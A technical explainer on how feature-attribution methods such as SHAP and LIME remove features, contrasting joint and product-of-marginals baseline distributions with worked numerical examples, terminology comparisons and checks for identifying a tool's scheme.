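# Removing features by independent or joint draws: product-of-marginals and joint baseline distributions in feature attribution

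## What it means to remove a feature, and two ways to draw its replacement

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (an applicant's income, a patient's age) a positive or negative score for its share in moving the output away from some reference level. Many of the best-known methods find these scores by removing some features, recording how the output changes, and repeating this with other features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 published methods that work like this, including the widely used SHAP and LIME.

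Removing a feature usually means replacing its value with random values from a data set and averaging the model's outputs. When an analyst removes two or more features together, the replacement values in each draw can all come from the same row of the data set, or each can come from a separately drawn row. This choice can change the attribution scores, and it is easy to misreport because some papers use the same term for one option that others use for the opposite one.

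### Why a model cannot run with a gap in its input

A trained model with d features is a function f of d arguments, and most models return nothing until all d have values. A linear model multiplies every feature by a coefficient and adds up the results; with one value blank there is no sum. A decision tree that splits on income needs an income to pick a branch. (Some tree software has a rule for blanks, but that rule is then somebody's choice of what removal means.)

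So the analyst has to build a second function from f that takes an input and a list of features to keep. Covert and colleagues' basic requirement is that the values of features not on the list do not affect the output. Some popular methods fail this requirement. Blurring part of an image leaves large shapes, such as mountains, visible. For tabular data, LIME replaces a categorical value with a draw from the *other* categories, so the replacement still depends on the original value.

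Retraining a separate model for every subset of features would meet the requirement. But 20 features have more than a million subsets, and the outputs would come from models other than the one that made the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) dropped retraining in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, a year after using it, partly because it requires the original training set and ties the explanation to one learning algorithm.

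Plugging in a single neutral value takes much less computation, if such a value exists, but zero often isn't neutral. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model with gender among its features, whose prediction for a man is explained by comparison with an input of all zeros. Gender gets a score of 0 if male is coded as 0, but −10 if male is coded as 1 and the model is adjusted to keep every prediction the same. Using the column mean avoids this problem, but the mean of a gender column is a value between male and female that no one in the data has.

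With averaging, the analyst doesn't have to find the one right replacement value. They run the model many times with different replacements and take the mean output as its prediction without the feature. Averaging doesn't settle where the replacements should come from, and the removal schemes differ on this.

### Coalition values and the Shapley formula

The input being explained is x = (x₁, …, x_d). The features in a set S keep their values from x, and the others are removed. Each removed feature takes its value from another input r, such as a row of the training data. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) calls the result the *composite input*. If x = (40, 30, 50) and r = (10, 40, 0), keeping only the third feature gives (10, 40, 50). The distribution that supplies r is the *baseline distribution*, also called the background or reference distribution.

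The *coalition value* v(S) is the average of f over such composite inputs, where only the features in S are kept. (The term comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is what a group S of players can earn together.) The coalition value equals the prediction f(x) when every feature is kept and the *base value* v(∅) when every feature is removed. Merrick and Taly subtract the base value from every coalition value so that the empty coalition has value zero. This doesn't change the scores, because every coalition value shifts by the same amount.

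There are 2^d coalition values, which the analyst wants to reduce to d scores. The obvious shortcut, removing one feature at a time from the full input and recording the drop in output, can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show this with a model that returns 1 if feature 1 *or* feature 2 equals 1. For the input (1, 1), removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both features score zero even though together they account for the whole result.

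The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group among its members, avoids this by looking at every subset. Start with all features removed and restore them one at a time, in random order. The score of feature i is the average change in the coalition value at the moment i comes back:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and the fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Two features have only two orderings, so the formula shrinks to

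φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ]

φ₂ = ½ [ v({2}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({1}) ]

In the *or* example, suppose all four inputs are equally likely. Three of the four give a 1, so the base value is ¾, and the other three coalition values are all 1. Each feature then scores ½ × ¼ + ½ × 0 = ⅛. The two scores add up to ¼, the difference between the prediction and the base value. Shapley scores always sum to this difference, f(x) − v(∅), whatever the number of features. So if two removal schemes have different base values, their scores for the same prediction have different sums.

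Authors often defend Shapley scores by citing a theorem that no other rule satisfies a certain short list of fairness axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that the theorem applies only once the value function v is fixed, and that the model alone does not determine v. Each way of removing features produces its own v, and so its own "unique" scores for the same prediction.

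### Joint removal and product removal

*Joint removal* sets

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, R) ], with R from the joint distribution of the removed features.

Here x_S is the kept values, R is the replacement values, and E is the average over draws. When the baseline distribution is a data set, the analyst picks a random row, copies its values for all the removed features, and runs the model on the result. Repeating this and averaging the outputs gives v(S).

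*Product removal* uses the same average but draws each component of R separately, from that feature's own marginal distribution (how often each value occurs in that column, ignoring the other columns). The analyst picks a new row for each removed feature and copies that feature's value from it. The method is called product removal because the probability of a combination of independent draws is the product of their separate probabilities.

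Suppose a model has learned to predict a worker's weekly pay as hours × hourly rate + bonus, and the baseline data are these four rows:

| Row | Hours | Hourly rate | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 60 |

The explained worker has 40 hours, a rate of 30 and a bonus of 50, so the prediction is 1,250. If we keep the bonus and remove hours and rate, every composite input has a bonus of 50 and takes its hours and rate from values in the data. The grid shows the model's output for each pair of hours and rate. Bold marks the pairs that appear together in a row of the data.

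| | Rate 10 | Rate 20 | Rate 30 | Rate 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 hours** | 150 | 250 | 350 | **450** |
| **20 hours** | 250 | 450 | **650** | 850 |
| **30 hours** | 350 | **650** | 950 | 1,250 |
| **40 hours** | **450** | 850 | 1,250 | 1,650 |

Joint removal averages the four bold cells and gives 550, while product removal averages all sixteen and gives 675. The extra twelve cells include one for a worker with 40 hours at a rate of 40, although everyone in the data with long hours has a low rate.

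If we also keep the rate and remove only the hours, both schemes average the same four composite inputs, with pay of 350, 650, 950 and 1,250, and both get 800. A single removed feature has no other feature to be drawn jointly with, so the schemes can differ only on coalitions that leave out at least two features.

Joint removal preserves the dependence among the removed features but ignores their dependence on the kept ones. The first calculation, for example, combined the bonus of 50 with hours and rates from workers whose bonuses were 0, 20, 40 and 60. Both schemes can therefore produce composite inputs that would never occur.

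Three other schemes come up often. *Fixed-baseline removal* sets each removed feature to its value in one chosen reference input. *Uniform removal* draws each removed feature uniformly from its range of possible values, regardless of how common each value is in the data. *Conditional removal* draws the removed features from their distribution among inputs that share the kept values, so v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. Whether this counts as removal is disputed.

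Merrick and Taly ran four of these schemes on a toy model small enough to check by hand. A moving company's model recommends hiring an applicant only if the applicant is male and lifts well. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. There are no women who lift well. The applicant being explained is a man who lifts well, so the prediction is 1. The scores in the first four rows are Merrick and Taly's. The coalition values follow from their data, and the last row uses the same arithmetic with a woman who doesn't lift well as the reference input.

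| Scheme | Base value | Keep "male" only | Keep "lifts well" only | Score of "male" | Score of "lifts well" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Conditional | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Fixed baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The model treats its two features the same way, and the applicant has the same value on both. Joint removal still gives lifting nine times the score of being male, because 90% of applicants in the baseline data are men, so learning that this one is a man changes the expected output little. Joint and product removal differ only in the base value. Under joint removal, it is the share of applicants who are both male and good lifters, 0.50. Under product removal, it is the share of men times the share of good lifters,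 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, as if the two were independent. The Shapley formula splits the 0.05 gap evenly, so each feature's score is 0.025 higher under product removal.

### Where the schemes came from

The oldest related method is the permutation test, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. The analyst shuffles one column of the data and measures how much worse the model's predictions get. Covert and colleagues class this with the joint methods, but it could equally be classed as product removal because it removes only one feature at a time.

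Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method, IME (Interactions Method for Explanation), removes whole sets of features and combines the results with the Shapley formula. Their definition averages over every possible combination of feature values with equal weight, and they state that they assume a uniform distribution. The instruction in their sampling algorithm, however, is only to choose a random instance. In context, that means a random point in the whole feature space, which agrees with the definition, but a programmer who takes it to mean a random row of the data will implement joint removal. Merrick and Taly treat IME as uniform but note in a footnote that the papers on the method are somewhat unclear on this point.

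*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) is the standard citation for product removal, but it uses joint removal for sets of inputs. When it extends its measure, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), from one input to a set, it draws the replacements from the joint distribution of that set. (Its S is the set of *replaced* features, the reverse of the convention above.) Its estimation formulas likewise copy the replaced features as a block from each row of the data set. Covert and colleagues, Merrick and Taly, and Sundararajan and Najmi all describe QII as drawing from the product of the marginals.

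In a later, more ambiguous passage, Datta and colleagues restrict themselves to interventions "drawn independently from the priors of the given input". This could mean that the replaced inputs are independent of one another, or only that they are independent of the kept ones. The product reading seems to have started with this sentence or a similar one, and it has persisted. Scores labeled "QII" may therefore come from either scheme, so identifying which one requires checking the code.

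Joint removal became popular through KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017 as part of SHAP. According to Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg, SHAP was originally defined with conditional removal. Conditional averages are hard to compute, so the 2017 paper suggested ignoring the dependence between kept and removed features. This approximation became the default in the SHAP software, and some researchers now prefer it on its merits. Chen and colleagues suggest that joint removal may be more common than product removal because it assumes only that the removed features are independent of the kept ones, not of each other.

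### The names in the literature

Much of the confusion comes from the word "marginal". In probability, a marginal distribution is what remains of a larger distribution after averaging out some of its variables, and it can cover one variable or several. The distribution of all the removed features together is therefore both marginal, because the kept features are averaged out, and joint, because it covers several features. Covert and colleagues correctly call it the "joint marginal distribution".

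Merrick and Taly use "joint-marginal" for the product of the single-feature marginals, which is the distribution used in product removal. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), an audit of eight Shapley variants, follows them in calling product removal "Joint-Marginal", and it calls joint removal "Marginal". *Explaining by Removing*, however, uses a phrase nearly identical to "joint-marginal" for joint removal.

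Joint removal is also called "interventional" removal. The name refers to causal intervention, which means setting a variable by hand instead of observing it, but here the analyst sets only the model's input. Changing the income field on a loan application, for example, does not change the applicant's income. Chen and colleagues use "marginal" instead to avoid this confusion.

| Name | Where it appears | Scheme |
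|---|---|---|
| "Marginal" | Chen and colleagues; Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | Joint removal |
| "Joint marginal" | Covert and colleagues | Joint removal |
| "Input distribution" | Merrick and Taly | Joint removal |
| "Interventional" | An older name that Chen and colleagues mention | Joint removal |
| "Joint-marginal" | Merrick and Taly; Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | Product removal |
| "Product of marginals" | Chen and colleagues; Sundararajan and Najmi | Product removal |
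| "Random baseline" | Sundararajan and Najmi | Joint removal if the baselines are rows of data |
| "Baseline Shapley" | Sundararajan and Najmi | Fixed-baseline removal |
| "Observational" | An older name that Chen and colleagues mention | Conditional removal |

The term "random baseline" doesn't specify the kind of removal, because Sundararajan and Najmi leave the distribution of the baselines open. Their formula replaces the removed features with values from one complete, randomly drawn baseline input. The same code performs joint removal if the baselines are complete rows of the data, and product removal if they are artificial rows with each column filled independently. Joint Baseline Shapley, despite its name, is a different construction from all of these.

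## Computing the scores under each scheme

The names are unreliable, but the procedures behind them are short. Joint removal draws one of the n rows in the background table and copies all the removed values from it, whereas product removal draws a separate row for each removed feature. (Two features may land on the same row by chance.)

### Drawing the replacement values

The two schemes can differ by one line of code. The joint sampler in xplainfi (2026), an R package for measuring feature importance, draws one row number for each input and copies every removed feature from that row. Moving the draw inside a loop over the features would make the same code perform product removal.

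Another way to get product draws is to shuffle each column of the background table separately and then follow the joint procedure on the shuffled table. Each row of the shuffled table combines values from independently chosen rows of the original, so copying a block from it amounts to drawing each feature separately. Shuffling the kept features' columns too doesn't affect the result, because the values from x overwrite them.

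This works on average over many shuffles, but one shuffle contains only n of the possible combinations. The four-worker pay table in the previous section allows sixteen pairs of hours and rate, and a single shuffle produces only four of them. With a small table, it's safer to shuffle repeatedly or to stack many copies of the table before shuffling.

Under joint removal, a background table of n rows gives each coalition only n possible composite inputs, so if the table is small, the analyst can skip the random draws and run the model once per row. Under product removal, k removed features have n^k combinations, which is 10 billion for 100 rows and 5 removed features.

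### The mover-hiring example by hand

The scores in the previous section for Merrick and Taly's moving company are easy to derive by hand. Each applicant is a pair (male, lifts well), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model returns 1 only for (1, 1), the applicant being explained.

When both features are removed, the composite input is just the replacement itself. In the data, 90% of applicants are male and 50% lift well, so the two schemes draw the four possible replacements with these probabilities:

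| Replacement | Model output | Joint | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 |

There are four coalition values:

- With neither feature kept, the output is 1 only when the replacement is (1, 1). So v(∅) is 0.5 under joint removal and 0.45 under product removal.
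- With only "male" kept, the output is 1 when the drawn applicant lifts well, so v({male}) = 0.5 under both schemes.
- With only "lifts well" kept, the output is 1 when the drawn applicant is male, so v({lifts well}) = 0.9 under both schemes.
- With both kept, the output is the prediction itself, 1.

The two-feature Shapley formula then gives, for joint removal,

φ(male) = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.05

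φ(lifts well) = ½ (0.9 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.45

and for product removal,

φ(male) = ½ (0.5 − 0.45) + ½ (1 − 0.9) = 0.075

φ(lifts well) = ½ (0.9 − 0.45) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.475

The joint scores add up to 0.5 and the product scores to 0.55, because the base values differ.

Under joint removal, the base value is the model's average prediction on the background rows. A programmer switching to product removal may easily reuse that number by mistake, which in this example would mean using 0.5 instead of 0.45. With only two features, the two schemes differ only in the base value, so the supposed product scores would come out as 0.05 and 0.45, the same as the joint scores.

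The unequal scores don't violate the symmetry axiom, one of the fairness conditions that single out the Shapley value. The axiom is a condition on v, not on f, and requires equal scores only for features that add the same amount to every coalition. The model treats "male" and "lifts well" alike, but keeping the first gives a coalition value of 0.5 and keeping the second gives 0.9. This asymmetry comes from the background data, as is easiest to see by comparing the applicant with one reference input at a time.

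### Scores against a single reference input

Under fixed-baseline removal with a reference input r, each coalition value v_r(S) is a single model output. The Shapley formula turns these outputs into scores that explain the difference between f(x) and f(r). Merrick and Taly call this a single-reference game. Their Proposition 1 is that the scores under a baseline distribution are the average of the single-reference scores:

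φ_i(v) = E[ φ_i(v_R) ], with R drawn from the baseline distribution.

The proof takes two lines:

1. By the definition of the coalition value, v(S) = E[ v_R(S) ] for every S.
2. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of coalition values, and its weights don't depend on R, so averaging before or after applying it gives the same result.

The proposition covers joint, product, uniform and fixed-baseline removal, each of which uses the same distribution of R for every coalition. It doesn't cover conditional removal, where the distribution of the replacements changes with the set of kept features.

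The single-reference scores for the mover model need almost no calculation. If the reference is a man who can't lift, for example, the explained applicant differs from him only in lifting, so lifting gets the whole difference of 1 in the model's output.

| Reference | Score of "male" | Score of "lifts well" | Weight under joint | Weight under product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
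| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Multiplying the scores by the joint weights gives 0.1 × ½ = 0.05 for "male" and 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45 for "lifts well". The product weights give 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075 and 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475. Only the weights differ between the schemes, not the scores in the two middle columns. Product removal gives some weight to women who lift well, whom the data doesn't contain.

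The table also shows why lifting scores higher. The references (1, 1) and (0, 0) contribute equally to both features, so the gap between the scores is P(1, 0) − P(0, 1), the fraction of references that are men who can't lift well minus the fraction that are women who can. Adding P(1, 1) to both terms turns this into P(male) − P(lifts well), or 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The gap therefore depends only on how common each trait is by itself, which product removal doesn't change, so it is 0.4 under both schemes.

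This confirms Merrick and Taly's explanation that the two features differ in their marginal distributions, not in their effects on the model. They regard the result as an artifact that gives too little credit to features with common values. Whether it is a defect depends on what the reader wants to know. "Because he is male" is a poor answer to someone asking why this applicant did better than most others, since 90% of the others are male too. But someone checking the model for sex discrimination could take a score of 0.05 to mean that sex hardly matters, even though the model rejects every woman.

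### Estimating the scores when there are many features

With more than a few features, computing all 2^d coalition values takes too long. Proposition 1 allows a shortcut that samples reference inputs and orderings together:

1. Draw a reference input r. For joint removal, this is a complete background row. For product removal, it is an artificial row, with each feature's value copied from a separately drawn row.
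2. Put the features in a random order, chosen independently of r.
3. Start from r and switch the features to their values in x one at a time, in that order. Run the model after each switch and credit the change in output to the feature just switched.
4. Repeat from step 1, and average the credits for each feature.

Each pass takes d + 1 model runs. Here is one pass under each scheme for the pay model (hours × rate + bonus) and the worker with 40 hours, a rate of 30 and a bonus of 50. The joint pass takes the hours, rate and bonus from row 1 of the pay table. The product pass takes the hours from row 1, the rate from row 4 and the bonus from row 2.

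| | Joint: input | Joint: output | Product: input | Product: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (10, 40, 0) | 400 | (10, 10, 20) | 120 |
| Switch hours | (40, 40, 0) | 1,600 | (40, 10, 20) | 420 |
| Switch rate | (40, 30, 0) | 1,200 | (40, 30, 20) | 1,220 |
| Switch bonus | (40, 30, 50) | 1,250 | (40, 30, 50) | 1,250 |

The joint pass gives hours a score of 1,200, the rate −400 and the bonus 50, while the product pass gives them 300, 800 and 30. Single passes vary this much because each uses one reference and one order. Averaging over all references and orders gives the exact scores, which are 475, 225 and 20 under joint removal and 412.5, 162.5 and 20 under product removal. Readers who write their own sampler can check it against these six numbers.

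Saving the scores for each reference, as well as the running average, is useful because large positive and negative scores can cancel. Merrick and Taly found this with a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. For one evening hour with a prediction of 210 rentals, hour of the day had an average score of 3 under joint removal, compared with 47 for temperature. But hour of the day had the largest absolute score of any feature in more than 60% of the single-reference comparisons. When they grouped the references by their scores, hour of the day averaged +140 in a group with a mean prediction of 28 rentals and −247 in a group with a mean prediction of 375.

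### What common tools do

The Python package SHAP removes features with an object called a masker. According to SHAP's documentation, the masker for ordinary tables, named "Independent", averages over the background data set and returns as many masked samples as that data set has rows. This fits joint removal, the software's default, with one composite input per background row. Although the masker's name suggests product removal, the replacement values are independent only of the kept features.

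The word "independence" causes the same trouble elsewhere. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) write in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that KernelSHAP "assumes feature independence", and the documentation of SHAP's sampling explainer has nearly the same phrase. If all features were independent, joint, product and conditional removal would draw from the same distribution and produce the same scores. The phrase therefore describes when the scores would match those from conditional removal, and a reader can't infer from it whether the code keeps rows whole. The sampling explainer's origin doesn't settle this either, because it extends Štrumbelj and Kononenko's IME, which they defined with uniform removal.

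Some other parts of SHAP use different schemes. According to SHAP's documentation, the "Impute" masker fills in removed features from the values of the kept ones, so it resembles conditional removal. One version of TreeSHAP, the SHAP variant for decision trees, uses no replacement values. When it reaches a split on a removed feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of the data that takes it. Covert and colleagues describe this as a rough approximation of conditional removal. A report that lists only "SHAP values" as its method therefore does not identify the removal scheme.

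SHAP users can get product removal in two ways. They can shuffle the values within each column of the background table separately, preferably after stacking several copies of the table, and then pass the result to the "Independent" masker. By default, the masker samples 100 rows from any larger table, so they should also raise its max_samples setting. They can also write their own masker. SHAP's *Using a custom masker* shows the required form, a function that takes the list of kept features and the explained input and returns one or more rows for the model to average over. The tutorial's example sets the removed features to zero, but the function could instead return rows with separately drawn values for those features.

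In shapiq, another Python package for Shapley-based explanations, the marginal imputer fills in removed features. Its joint_marginal_distribution setting gives joint removal when True, the default, and product removal when False. Merrick and Taly use "joint-marginal" to mean product removal, so a user who follows their terminology and sets this to True will get joint removal instead.

According to its source code, shapiq uses the shuffling method for the product option. Each time the imputer draws replacement values, it shuffles every column of the background table and then takes rows from the result without replacement, 100 by default. With a fixed random seed, it repeats the same shuffle on every call, so a user who averages several runs has to change the seed between them.

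The R package xplainfi has a separate sampler for each scheme but calls both "marginal". According to its *MarginalSampler* page, one shuffles the features independently and the other copies complete reference rows. Only the second keeps the dependence among the removed features. The *MarginalReferenceSampler* page equates it with "marginal imputation" in work on SAGE, a method by Covert and colleagues that scores features by their effect on a model's accuracy over a whole data set. However, a reader could easily take the phrase "features are marginalized independently" on the *MarginalSAGE* page to mean product removal.

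LIME's method for tabular data fits neither scheme. According to Covert and colleagues, it draws each removed feature separately, as product removal does, but not from that feature's marginal distribution. For a categorical feature, it draws from the categories other than the one being explained. Removing a feature with only two categories therefore always flips it, so removing "male" from a male applicant would produce a woman every time, even though 90% of applicants are men. For a numerical feature, LIME by default divides the range into quantile bins, chooses a bin other than the one with the explained value, and draws from a truncated normal distribution inside it. LIME also fits a linear model to the outputs instead of using the Shapley formula, so its scores would differ from SHAP's even with identical draws.

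*Prediction Explanation with Dependence-Aware Shapley Values* (2026) documents shapr, an R package built for conditional removal. According to its description, the package estimates the "true Shapley values" more accurately than methods that assume independence. This claim presupposes that the conditional scheme defines the true values, which advocates of joint removal would dispute.

### A test for an unfamiliar tool

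When the documentation is unclear, a small example with known answers can identify the scheme. One such example uses the model f = x₁ × x₂, a background table with two rows, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the input (1, 1). The base value is the average output when both features are removed. Joint removal draws whole rows, so outputs of 0 and 1 are equally likely and the base value is 0.5. Product removal draws each feature separately, so all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally likely. Only (1, 1) gives an output of 1, so the base value is 0.25.

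Conditional removal also has a base value of 0.5, because there is nothing to condition on when no features are kept. Running the tool again with f = x₁, a model that ignores the second feature, can detect it. Under joint and product removal, x₂ scores 0 because changing it never changes the output. Under conditional removal, keeping only x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, because the two are equal in every background row. The coalition value is then 1 instead of 0.5, and the score of x₂ is ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25.

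| Scheme | Base value, f = x₁ × x₂ | Score of each feature, f = x₁ × x₂ | Score of x₁, f = x₁ | Score of x₂, f = x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a tool reports Shapley scores but no base value, the base value is the prediction minus the sum of the scores. For f = x₁ × x₂ with a prediction of 1, the scores sum to 0.5 under joint removal, so the base value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Under product removal they sum to 0.75, so the base value is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

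A base value of 0.25 doesn't prove that a tool uses product removal. Uniform removal gives the same value here because 0 and 1 are equally common in each column, and replacing every removed feature with its column mean also gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The schemes' base values all differ if the background includes a second copy of the row (1, 1) and the model returns 1 when both features equal exactly 1 and 0 otherwise. They are then 2/3 for joint removal, 4/9 for product removal, 1/4 for uniform removal over the two categories and 0 for column means.

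Tools that shuffle need a larger table. With only two background rows, a single shuffle either leaves the pairs intact or produces (0, 1) and (1, 0). For f = x₁ × x₂, the base value in shapiq with the product option would therefore be 0.5 or 0 instead of 0.25. With 1,000 copies of each row, the base value should usually fall within about 0.01 of 0.25. It is stored in the imputer's empty_prediction attribute. By default, shapiq subtracts the base value from every coalition value, so evaluating the empty coalition directly returns 0 under either scheme. Tools that estimate conditional distributions also need many rows, and they will only approximate the 0.25 for x₂.

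The base value can still mislead if a tool computes it separately from the other coalition values, for example by averaging the model's predictions on the original rows. A more direct check is to wrap the model in a function that logs each input the tool sends it. With three features, background rows (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and (2, 2, 2) as the input to explain, any 2 in the log is a kept value. Joint removal copies all the removed features from a single background row, so it can produce inputs such as (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) but not (2, 0, 1).

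## Working out when the two schemes will disagree

An analyst can often tell whether joint and product removal will give different scores before computing either set. Let D(S) be the gap between the two coalition values for the same kept features S:

D(S) = v_joint(S) − v_product(S)

The Shapley formula adds up coalition values with fixed weights, which are the same under both schemes. The difference between a feature's two scores is therefore the Shapley value of the gap:

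φ_i(v_joint) − φ_i(v_product) = φ_i(D)

If D(S) is zero for every S, the scores match exactly.

### When the gap is zero

The gap between the two schemes is zero for any coalition that leaves out at most one feature. Permutation importance shuffles one column at a time, so the choice of scheme can't affect it. But analysts who permute a group of related columns at once must choose between moving the group's values as a block and shuffling each column separately.

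The gap is also zero if the removed features are independent of one another in the baseline distribution, because their joint distribution is then the product of their marginals. Dependence between kept and removed features doesn't matter, because neither scheme uses it. But the removed features must be independent as a group, not just in pairs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are separate fair coin flips (0 or 1) and x₃ is 1 exactly when they differ. Any two of the three are independent, but the three are never all 1, so x₁x₂x₃ averages 0 under joint removal and 1/8 under product removal.

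Finally, the gap is zero if the removed features don't interact in the model. With the kept features fixed, the output is then a sum of functions that each depend on one removed feature. The average of this sum is the sum of the functions' averages, even if the features are dependent, and each average depends only on one feature's marginal distribution.

In an additive model, f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d), the two schemes give the same value for every coalition. Under either scheme, feature i's attribution is g_i(x_i) minus the average of g_i over the baseline data. Linear regression without product terms is additive, and so is a boosted ensemble in which each tree splits on only one feature.

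Conditional removal can give different scores from joint and product removal even when the model is additive. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, computed scores for f = −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), using normal features with mean 0. With independent features, the scores are the coefficients, −2, 1.5 and 0.5. With correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, conditional removal gave −0.39, −0.03 and 0.41. Joint and product removal would both still give the coefficients.

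Whether a model is additive can depend on the scale of its output. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) lists several common models whose output is a product with one factor per feature, such as log-link regression and the Cox model for survival data. The logarithm of such an output is additive, but the features interact on the original scale.

For f = exp(x₁ + x₂), with two standard normal features, a correlation of 0.9 and the input (1, 1), the prediction is 7.39. The base value is 6.69 under joint removal and 2.72 under product removal, so each feature scores 0.35 under joint removal and 2.34 under product removal. If the analyst explains log f = x₁ + x₂, each feature scores 1 under both. Similarly, logistic regression is additive in the log-odds but not in the probability.

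### Two features

In a model with two features, only the empty coalition leaves out more than one, so D(∅) is the only gap that can differ from zero. The two-feature Shapley formula gives

φ₁(D) = ½ [ D({1}) − D(∅) ] + ½ [ D({1,2}) − D({2}) ] = −½ D(∅)

and the same for feature 2. Each joint score is the product score minus half the gap in base values, as in the mover-hiring example.

If the model multiplies its two features, f = x₁x₂, the gap is their covariance in the baseline distribution:

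D(∅) = E[R₁R₂] − E[R₁] E[R₂] = Cov(R₁, R₂)

Suppose both features are standard normal with correlation r, and the input is (1, 1). Keeping one feature and removing the other gives a coalition value of 0, because the removed feature averages 0. The base value is r under joint removal and 0 under product removal. Each feature therefore scores ½ (0 − r) + ½ (1 − 0) = (1 − r)/2 under joint removal and ½ under product removal.

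| Correlation r | Joint: base value | Joint: each score | Product: base value | Product: each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 |

With r = 0.9, the features usually have the same sign, so the model's output averages 0.9 on the data and a prediction of 1 is close to average. Product removal compares the same prediction with the model's average output over randomly paired feature values, which is 0 whatever the correlation. The table would be the same for any two features with mean 0 and variance 1, even if they weren't normally distributed.

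The two schemes can even give a feature scores with opposite signs. Each feature scores (x₁x₂ − r)/2 under joint removal and x₁x₂/2 under product removal, so the signs differ whenever x₁x₂ lies between 0 and r. At (0.5, 0.5) with r = 0.9, each feature scores −0.325 under joint removal and 0.125 under product removal. Switching schemes doesn't change how the two features rank, though, because it shifts both scores by the same amount.

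When the interaction is a plain product, the covariance determines whether the two schemes agree. For other interactions, their scores can differ even if every correlation is 0. Let x₁ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let x₂ = x₁². Their covariance is 0, so the two schemes agree on f = x₁x₂. But f = x₁²x₂ has a base value of 2/3 under joint removal and 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 under product removal.

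### More features, and a change in ranking

A product of two features causes the same shift inside a larger model. In the pay model (hours × rate + bonus), hours and rate have a covariance of −125, so each should score 62.5 higher under joint removal, while the bonus should be unaffected. The exact scores in the previous section match these predictions. Hours, for example, scored 475 under joint removal and 412.5 under product removal.

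If a model contains several products, with coefficient c_ij on x_i x_j, the shifts add up. Feature i's joint score differs from its product score by

−½ Σ_j c_ij Cov(R_i, R_j)

where the sum runs over the features that i multiplies. An analyst who knows the coefficients and the covariance matrix can calculate this without running the model. The shift is the same for every explained input.

Only the interacting features' attributions differ between the two schemes, so the ranking of features can differ too. An example is f = x₁x₂ + 0.6x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). In the baseline data, x₁ and x₂ are the same fair coin flip recorded twice, and x₃ is a separate fair flip. Two gaps are nonzero, D(∅) and D({3}), and both equal the covariance of x₁ and x₂, which is ½ − ¼ = ¼.

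| | Joint | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Score of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Score of x₂ | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Score of x₃ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sum of scores | 0.80 | 1.05 |

The third feature ranks first under joint removal and last under product removal, although its score doesn't change. Restoring x₃ adds 0.6 × (1 − ½) = 0.30 regardless of the other two features. The ranking reverses in this way for any coefficient on x₃ between 0.5 and 0.75. Below 0.5 it ranks last under both schemes, and above 0.75 it ranks first under both.

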